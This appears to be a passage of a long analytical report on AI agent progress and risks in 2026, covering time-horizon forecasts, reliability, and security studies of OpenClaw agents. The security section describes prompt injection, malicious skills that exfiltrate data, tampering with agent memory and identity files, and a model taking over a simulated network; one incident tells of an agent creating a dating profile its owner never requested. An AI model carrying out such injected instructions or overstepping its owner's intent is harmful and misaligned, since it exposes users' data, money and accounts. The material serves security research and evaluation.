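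Longer tasks are expensive to create, and Cotra suspects that the concept of a time horizon starts to fail at this length. If one person needs an hour to debug a single fault, three people can't do it in 20 minutes, but a team can usually divide up a month-long software project. METR already refuses to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter ones, a group of agents that can each manage 80 hours of work might complete projects of almost any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability.

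Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and don't tire, so they can write far more documentation than a human team would, and the approach could work for a surprising number of projects. The issue is less pressing for personal agents. Most of the jobs people give to Muse or Dots are already shorter than the horizons in the table, so reliability and judgement probably limit those agents more than task length does.

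### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures a narrower ability. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take them over without human help.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute then built harder simulations. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

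Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

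The change since April is still large. The setup error probably made Zero Energy easier than the institute intended, but the network had no planted weakness, and the model found a route every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

These results support METR's finding of rapid growth, and they come from a different organisation using a different kind of test. They can't confirm the speed, because a solved network has no natural unit, and so one success in April and another in December don't give a doubling time. The institute also now shares METR's problem of models reaching the top of the test. A model that succeeds in all 12 attempts gets the same score whether it only just managed them or could have done far more.

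### Forecasts that were too fast

Several influential expectations for AI agents in 2025 turned out to be too high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. In August, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 but without the large jump he had thought possible.

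*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also looked too fast. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and then improving rapidly. Readers in the discussion that tdo started compared GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, with the scenario's steepest curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon of any model measured by the end of that year. Its 50% horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly well under four hours. The scenario also had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August, but the best score by then was about 75%.

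### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend would have taken that to somewhat under 20 hours, and she added a few hours because recent growth might be faster than that trend.

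Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called those forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She pointed out that agents had already done some very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions).

Nearly all of the spread in her forecast comes from the choice of METR trend. A time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 18 hours in 13 months if it doubled every seven months. With the 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks after her forecast, it would reach about 41 hours, almost exactly her 80th percentile. With the 89-day doubling time, it would reach about 109 hours. All three trends fit METR's data, so the forecast depended mainly on how many years of history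 to include.

Her January median was almost certainly too low. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February and then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would reach about 80 hours in early December. Even starting from the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives about 36 hours. The revised guess is harder to judge, because starting from the top of the interval gives about 450 hours. These projections all assume that growth continues at this rate, so they can't test whether it will.

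The AI Futures Project also came to expect faster progress. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

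The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

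The August model therefore did badly if METR's estimate is right, though its forecast looks much better if the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

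Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several calculations. Extending a trend in the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027. The date is mid-2028 when based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. The group's full model, restricted to versions that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027. These dates are close together but not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so an error in either would shift more than one date in the same direction.

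The time-horizon data don't show a comparable jump. Between January and November, the headline doubling time fell from 131 days to about 110, which means progress sped up by roughly a fifth. Both findings can be right, because a line fitted over years responds slowly to a change in recent months, and METR's assessment covered one company's progress while the time-horizon plot covers public models from many developers. If the speed of progress has really doubled, the change should become visible in the plot during 2027.

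### What the errors have in common

The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 missed in opposite directions by similar amounts. The eight-hour horizon Greenblatt had considered for August 2025 would have been 1.8 doublings above GPT-5's, and Cotra's 24 hours is about 1.8 doublings below the projected 80 hours. Both errors are roughly a factor of three in horizon length but only about half a year in time. The best measured horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year after the date Greenblatt had considered. On the same projection, it passed 24 hours in late spring, about seven months before Cotra's date.

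Forecasters also gave a lot of weight to the latest result. After GPT-5, people concluded that progress was slower than they had feared. Six months later, Opus 4.6 led Cotra to conclude the opposite. She said she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and the interval for Opus 4.6 covers most of the interval for Opus 4.5, so her update depended on the task counts and on examples from outside the benchmark. That was reasonable, but her revised forecast therefore rests partly on impressions of a few striking projects.

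Which quantity people check matters even more. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on time horizons and SWE-bench in 2025 than occurred. But its forecast of research acceleration now looks too slow, since Lifland and colleagues put METR's estimate of it five months ahead of the scenario.

By a third standard, the scenario is far too fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks their models complete 80% of the time. At that success rate, the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam also infers horizons from the models' general benchmark scores, and these are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons are extrapolations, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam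 discusses. Even so, errors in METR's human completion times are too small to explain ratios of 33 and 41.

Naam's comparison is consistent with the benchmark trend, because ability on clean tasks can grow tenfold a year while ability on messy ones starts lower and grows more slowly. The two kinds of task matter for different risks. Breaking into a network is close to a clean task, since the attacker can tell at once whether it worked, while running someone's affairs for a month is a messy one. Dangerous technical abilities may therefore arrive when the benchmark trend predicts, well before agents become dependable assistants. A developer planning its safety tests should allow for these abilities to arrive half a year earlier than its best forecast.

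## Tests on real work, judgement and reliability

The horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is based mostly on tasks that a program can score, so it isn't enough to establish how well agents do work that needs judgement, such as apologising to a client.

### Work without an answer key

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

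METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A design can probably meet this bar without being useful, since it can be clear and workable but measure something researchers already know. That would still be a lot of progress for one year. However, a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

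Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. That includes the two models at the top of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so high benchmark scores weren't enough. But a pass mark doesn't show how far a model fell short, because a draft that needs ten minutes of editing fails just like one that has to be thrown away. Many owners of personal agents would accept less than a research organisation does. They may also be worse at spotting faults, because people often delegate jobs they don't know how to do well, such as comparing insurance policies.

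OpenAI has published estimates of how often coding agents completed real research tasks without human help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of these agents inside the company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
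| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these into rough time horizons if the midpoint of each band represents the whole band. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit Naam's argument that horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmarks imply and that the gap is widening.

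These rates could understate progress. Employees who see an agent succeed may start giving it harder assignments of the same length. An assignment that needed one small correction also counts as a failure, even if the agent saved someone hours.

Success varied even more by type of work. OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Its researchers still use coding agents despite the low rates, and some run up bills of $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. An expert who recognises a failed attempt can discard it and lose little besides the computing cost.

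A more powerful model doesn't always do better when someone judges the result. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the older Opus 5.5 kept a lead on two tests in which a judge evaluates the finished work. He still uses Opus 5.5 for most things and finds it better at editing.

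### A person and an agent together

Most of these tests have the agent work alone, but many people work alongside one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, so METR's central estimate is a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

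The fixed task avoids two problems that METR described in its winter progress report. In earlier studies, people chose which work to bring based partly on how much they expected AI to help. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time taken on each task less informative.

The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps relative to no AI. The 1.8 figure also applies to only one level of performance on one task. If Fable 5 users found the biggest savings early, the ratio at the two-hour mark could be quite different. METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

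This task was also verifiable, because running time is easy to measure. Participants could still supply judgement, for example by dropping an unpromising idea, and the newer model made them much faster. A personal agent's owner could supply judgement too, but products like Dots appeal to people largely because owners don't have to.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that answers one version correctly also gets the others right.

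The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a question family correctly across repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8%, meaning they gave at least one wrong answer in about one family in seven. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The weakest of the 12 models that the paper compares in detail scored 18.6%, although it almost always got at least one answer in a family right.

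The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. A person might not score 100% under the strict rule either, since people also miscount mugs and "easy" here means that a majority can answer.

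Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. This is a problem for agents that use websites by looking at the screen, because an agent that misreads which box is ticked may not fix the mistake by thinking for longer.

### How small errors add up

Rebooking a flight, updating a calendar and writing to a hotel can take dozens of actions. If an agent gets each action right with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n actions is

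1 − r^n

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each action right 99% of the time has about a 39% chance of making at least one error in a 50-action job. Getting that chance below 5% requires about 99.9% reliability per action, or a tenth as many errors. Even then, a 200-action job would have an 18% chance of at least one error.

Independence means that an error on one action doesn't change the chance of an error on another. Suppose instead that an agent misunderstands one request in a hundred and gets all 50 actions in that job wrong, but does every other job perfectly. Its average is still 99% per action, but only 1% of jobs go wrong. If no job contains more than one error, half of all jobs go wrong at the same average. So with 99% reliability per action, anywhere from 1% to 50% of jobs could contain an error.

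Real agents are probably somewhere in between. GPT-5 failed some of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt and completed others every time, which suggests that errors cluster in certain jobs, leaving more of the others without errors.

The 39% figure can hold even if errors aren't independent, as long as each action has a 99% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were. What happens after the first error doesn't affect the calculation, but it can make the damage much worse, because later actions build on that error.

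Agents can also correct their own errors. If an agent fixes four in five before they matter, lasting errors fall to 0.2% per action, and the chance that a 50-action job contains at least one falls to about 10%. If the owner then reviews the result before paying and catches half of the remaining bad jobs, about 5% of all jobs get through with an error.

Those rates are only illustrative, and the two checks catch different errors. An agent can easily detect an error when a page rejects its booking code. But if it misread Tuesday as Thursday, it may check the booking against Thursday and find nothing wrong. The traveller would probably notice the wrong day, but she wouldn't notice that the agent had overlooked a better flight. Asking her to approve all 50 actions might work worse than asking once, because of approval fatigue.

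Some evidence suggests that protections in the harness help. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its agent products normally use. It says the model did better with the default protections on. This is the company's own test, and results on such tasks don't give an error rate for ordinary use.

The formula also treats every error as equally serious. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that share, with a 1% error rate on every kind of action, about one 50-action job in 250 would contain an irreversible error. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users delegated one such job a day, there would be about 10,000 irreversible errors a day before any corrections. The share could well be higher for personal agents, because nearly half of Anthropic's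 sample was software work, which is usually easier to undo.

### From research offices to household errands

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark on which models operate a computer, more closely matches a personal agent's work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model still falls well short of the reliability people would want from an agent that handles their bills.

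Even this evidence can't give a failure rate for Muse or Dots. A consumer product adds its own harness, memory and permissions to a model, and these can prevent errors or introduce new ones. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools and harnesses so that their results would reflect the model alone. METR's and Epoch AI's tasks came from research work, and specialists judged the results. Shopping and personal email involve different mistakes, and the owner may never discover some of them.

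The studies also don't measure how carefully ordinary owners check their agents' work. Researchers could find out by following a sample of owners for several months and comparing what the agents did with what the owners had wanted, including mistakes the owners missed. That would give an estimate of p, the chance that a task ends in harm, which can't be estimated from download counts or benchmark scores.

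### Does weak judgement make agents safer?

The results on judgement could be reassuring. An agent that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one would struggle to run a research programme alone, or to keep a harmful plan going through months of surprises. If the most serious dangers require that kind of independence, weak judgement delays them.

Models' weaknesses in judgement offer less protection where success is easy to check, as in breaking into a network, or where a person supplies the judgement. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed despite these weaknesses. Mowshowitz stresses that the assessment found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's grades for evaluation design also rose within a year, so this protection may not last.

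A personal agent with weak judgement can cause harm without planning to. If it has access to someone's mail and bank card, it can do damage just by misinterpreting which messages its owner wanted to delete.

High average ability can make this worse by encouraging people to stop checking. Suppose one agent fails at a third of its jobs, so its owner checks every job and catches 95% of the failures. About 1.7% of jobs then go wrong unnoticed. A better agent fails at only 3% of its jobs, so its owner checks one job in ten and catches 95% of the failures in those. About 2.7% of jobs then go wrong unnoticed, even though this agent fails less than a tenth as often.

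Personal experience is a poor guide to how much an agent's work needs checking. Someone whose agent has done 50 jobs without a mistake can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%, because an agent that fails that often has about a one in 20 chance of such a run. Success at one kind of job is also weak evidence of success at another, as OpenAI's results of 79% and 25% show.

The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Kelly and colleagues show that simple errors still happen, but rarely enough that an owner might not see one before trusting the agent with something important.

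Misplaced trust seems the greater worry for personal agents, though this is partly inference. The best evidence on how users check agents comes from Claude Code, where experienced users approved fewer actions manually but interrupted more often. People can't interrupt in the same way when a personal agent books their travel overnight.

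## Security tests and incident reports

Agents can cause harm through weak judgement, but attackers can also cause it deliberately, using prompt injection and malicious skills. Researchers have run controlled tests to measure how often these attacks succeed, and security firms, journalists and users have reported what went wrong after release. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenClaw and related agents, partly because anyone can install OpenClaw, read its code and attack their own copy.

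### Six agents and 205 attacks

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies have built on it. They gave each agent the same 205 dangerous requests, in 13 categories that follow the usual course of a break-in. Early categories include reconnaissance and discovery (gathering information about a computer and its network). Later ones include taking passwords, spreading to other computers, sending data out and destroying files. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the request.

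| Agent | Model, where specified | Successful attacks, out of 205 | Without reconnaissance and discovery, out of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | – | 33 (16%) | 12 (7%) |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (20%) | 14 (9%) |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24%) | 24 (15%) |
| ArkClaw | – | 61 (30%) | 32 (20%) |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41%) | 50 (31%) |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 (50%) | 67 (41%) |
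| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55%) | 75 (46%) |

More than 65% of the reconnaissance and discovery attacks succeeded on average, but many of those requests look like routine maintenance. An owner with a broken connection might ask an agent to list the computer's network settings, and the answer does no harm unless an attacker gets hold of it. Without these cases, the attack success rate for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini drops from 20% to 9%, while QClaw's is still 46%, down from 55%. QClaw carried out 12 of 14 attempts to take credentials, such as passwords and keys. It also carried out 12 of 15 attempts to send data out, while KimiClaw and MaxClaw blocked all 15.

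The best evidence on what the harness adds comes from comparing OpenClaw and KimiClaw when both used Kimi K2.5. Fifty attacks succeeded in OpenClaw and 84 in KimiClaw. Attempts to spread to other computers worked once in 12 tries in OpenClaw and eight times in KimiClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's more permissive rules and its ability to carry out longer sequences of steps. A harness can also remove weaknesses. OpenClaw sent data out in three of 15 cases and KimiClaw in none, perhaps because KimiClaw's web interface rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent.

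Changing the model inside OpenClaw made less difference, as 40 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with Kimi K2.5. One comparison of each kind isn't enough to show that harnesses generally matter more than models, but a safety test of the model alone would have missed a lot here. The paper also concludes that agents are much riskier than the same models on their own. That is surely true, but the published results cover only complete agents, so they don't measure the size of the gap.

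All these percentages measure how often an agent carries out a dangerous request after receiving it. An attacker must first get such a request to a private agent, for example through an email or a skill.

### Attacks on what an agent remembers

OpenClaw stores its skills, its memory, and a description of its owner and its own role in files that persist between sessions. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone tampers with these files. They connected a live installation to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and a computer's files, and designed 12 scenarios, including financial losses, leaks of private data and destruction of files. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The researchers checked this outside the agent, for example by seeing whether an email had arrived.

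| Model | Untouched files | Malicious skill | Tampered memory | Tampered identity files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 55% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 58% | 81% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 72% | 83% | 75% |

Tampering with an agent's files raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on the type of file. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in any particular model. That seems mostly right, although Opus 4.6 resisted attacks best in every condition, and attacks through memory succeeded half as often against it as against Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the attacks through skills still succeeded against Opus 4.6.

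The researchers also tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5. The best was a checklist that the agent goes through before acting. It cut the success rate of attacks using tampered memory from 89.2% to 17.5%, but it cut the rate for malicious skills only from 88.5% to 63.8%. A skill can contain code that runs without the model ever reading it, so a more careful model doesn't help. Stopping that code would require a strong check outside the model, such as a sandbox.

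Another defence was an instruction to all four models to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. It reduced the success rate of tampering from 87% to 5%, but no model let through more than 13% of harmless updates. Owners could approve the rest by hand, but that would bring back approval fatigue.

Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on four agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. OpenClaw failed against all 16 and NemoClaw against 11. IronClaw and Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, each failed against seven, though four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't to Nanobot. Repeating the IronClaw tests with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 gave mostly the same results, so a better model wouldn't have fixed these problems. The attacker was always either the author of an installed skill or someone with permission to message the agent. Several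 attacks, such as reading another user's conversations, therefore matter only when people share an agent.

Another test found OpenClaw's default defences even weaker than the 205-case evaluation did. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarises work by Shan and colleagues in which the defaults stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Depending on the study, OpenClaw fails against 20%, 25%, 83% or 100% of attacks. These figures are compatible because the researchers chose different attacks, gave the attacker different access and defined success differently, so it makes little sense to quote any of them as OpenClaw's failure rate.

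### Where the 26% figure comes from

Articles about agent security often state that 26% of about 31,000 public skills have at least one vulnerability. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, credit the figure to the technology company Cisco. Cisco's researchers, Chang, Narajala and Habler, cited it in January 2026 when they announced a tool for scanning skills, but they described it as "recent research" and not as their own finding.

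The figure almost certainly comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), in which Liu, Wang and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They collected the skills in December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, from two marketplaces other than ClawHub, OpenClaw's own. The figure therefore describes agent skills in general.

It also covers a wide range of problems, because Liu and colleagues count malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended any, such as asking for more permissions than the skill needs. Only 5.2% of the skills, or about 1,600, had severe patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. Some suspicious-looking skills are legitimate. Security testing tools had the highest rate, 67.4%, because they are designed to do things that look like attacks.

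The scanner's false alarms and missed vulnerabilities nearly cancel out. In a validation sample, about 87% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it caught about 83% of the vulnerable ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of vulnerable skills is 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%. The study also left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared. Marketplaces may have removed some of these for being malicious, so the share could have been higher earlier.

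Two later studies looked at OpenClaw's own skills. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* reports an audit of about 2,890 skills by ClawSecure, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. Zheng and colleagues ran three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and 0.69% by all three. Some disagreement is expected, because one scanner mainly looks for known malware while another looks at what the instructions mean. Any single percentage therefore depends heavily on the choice of scanner.

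The share of skills that are malicious differs from the share of users who install one. One popular malicious skill does more damage than a thousand that nobody downloads. Chang and colleagues tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had artificially pushed to first place in OpenClaw's skill repository. It silently sent data to a server that its author controlled, and its ranking would have reassured a cautious user.

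Malicious skills kept appearing for months. In early February, DShield, a security news service, listed a report by the firm Koi on 341 of them. Fadilpašić (*Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, 2026) reported more in late June, including two that steal data from Macs. *Context Matters* (2026) found 238,180 distinct skills across several marketplaces. Checking them all by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

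Attackers can also exploit the ordinary code libraries that agents depend on. In early 2026, someone stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used library, and released a malicious version that gave attackers remote control of computers. Zheng and colleagues report that the malicious version affected systems running OpenClaw, although the fault was not in OpenClaw's own code or in a skill.

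### Exposed installations, Moltbook and MoltMatch

By default, only the computer that runs OpenClaw can open its control page. Some owners put the page on the public internet so they could reach it from elsewhere. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a token, a kind of password, so strangers could find these agents but not necessarily control them. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, though they may not all have been online at the same time.

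In March, the security journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of control pages leaking complete configuration files, including the keys to other services. These were a small share of the tens of thousands online, but each leak could give a stranger access to everything the agent could reach.

Exposure may have fallen after that. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a blog post that uses Censys data, reports 63,070 live installations on 31 March, which it describes as a sharp fall from February. The March count is about three times the January count, but installations were identified differently in each, so the two counts can't show a trend.

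Keeping the control page private didn't remove the risk. In versions before 2026.1.29, clicking a malicious link could send the owner's token to an attacker, who could then run code on the owner's computer. Wang, Ba and colleagues also cite a report by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an agent running on the visitor's machine.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that a misconfigured database at Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, including private messages and keys, within days of the site's launch in late January. News reports by 1 February warned that anyone could take control of any agent's account. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw*, a blog post and so a weaker source, gives a much higher figure of 1.5 million agent tokens, along with 35,000 email addresses. It reports that Moltbook fixed the flaw within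 hours of learning about it.

The repair was quick, but it couldn't undo any copying that had already happened. A stolen key works until its owner replaces it, and owners who missed the news had no reason to replace theirs. The cause was an ordinary web-development mistake, not a flaw in a model or in OpenClaw. An agent's security therefore depends partly on every service where it or its owner opens an account.

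One incident that involved no attacker happened on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. In February, he discovered that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. He hadn't told it to, and he said the profile didn't reflect him authentically. Journalists at the news agency AFP also found a MoltMatch profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent.

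Luo's agent had permission to join such sites, so a rule against unauthorised access wouldn't have stopped it. The agent interpreted a broad instruction more broadly than he intended. One early audit suggests this is a general weakness. Zheng and colleagues report that an early version of OpenClaw passed 58.9% of the audit's tests but none of those on misunderstood intentions and unsafe assumptions.

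### How quickly OpenClaw's developers repaired flaws

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security advisories, or formal reports of flaws, from 31 January to 15 April. The first 73 arrived in 17 days, the next 150 in 12 days and the remaining 247 in about six and a half weeks. Repairs fell behind in the second half of February, when OpenClaw was receiving more than 12 advisories a day while its developers were still merging repairs for the first group.

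The slower pace after February doesn't necessarily mean the software had improved, since the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Pirch and colleagues report that CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, listed over 100 of the software's flaws by May, including five critical and 41 of high severity. Many advisories never get a CVE entry, so the two totals don't conflict.

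Most of the 470 advisories describe conventional software flaws. In one recurring mistake, OpenClaw identified people by details they could change, such as a name on a messaging service. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute many of the flaws to each part of the program checking permissions in its own way. Repairing one part can therefore leave the same weakness in another.

Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, which is the main route for prompt injection. This low count does not mean the risk is low, because researchers usually file advisories about problems developers can fix, and prompt injection has no complete fix.

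By the autumn, the process had improved. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of a programme run by OpenAI, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the results. The auditors confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. OpenClaw's developers had included the repairs in version 2.0, released three weeks before the audit became public. But some of the causes were familiar. Permissions didn't always carry over from one step of a task to the next, and a running task could keep using access the owner had withdrawn.

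| Problem | Public | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious link could give away control of an agent | – | Version 2026.1.29 |
| Open Moltbook database | By 1 February 2026 | Within hours of the report |
| First 73 advisories | 31 January to 16 February 2026 | Still in progress in late February |
| 24 flaws from the audit | 21 September 2026 | Version 2.0, 30 August 2026 |
| Sandbox off by default | By May 2026 | Not changed in version 2.0 |
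| Saved passwords and keys not encrypted on disk | By 31 August 2026 | Not changed in version 2.0 |

Unlike the other rows, the last two concern design choices, not mistakes in the code. The Register's review of version 2.0 criticised both, and added that the new shared sessions don't separate people's files or network access. A sandbox that is off by default protects only owners who know to switch it on, and version 2.0 probably attracted more people who don't know to do this, because it also made installation easier.

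New flaws continued to appear. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw, published on 26 September, in OpenClaw's connection to the messaging service Slack. Flaws often become public after they are fixed, so the date alone doesn't show that version 2.0 was vulnerable.

Security add-ons can have flaws too. NemoClaw puts OpenClaw in a sandbox to make it safer. In August, *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reported that a mistake in NemoClaw's network settings let malicious websites plant lasting instructions in agents.

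Frequent releases helped OpenClaw deliver repairs. Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0*, another blog post, puts the usual pace at 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. A repair can therefore reach the public almost as soon as it is ready, but an owner who updates once a month skips about 13 releases each time. Each release can also introduce flaws, and outside researchers can't properly examine a program that changes every two days.

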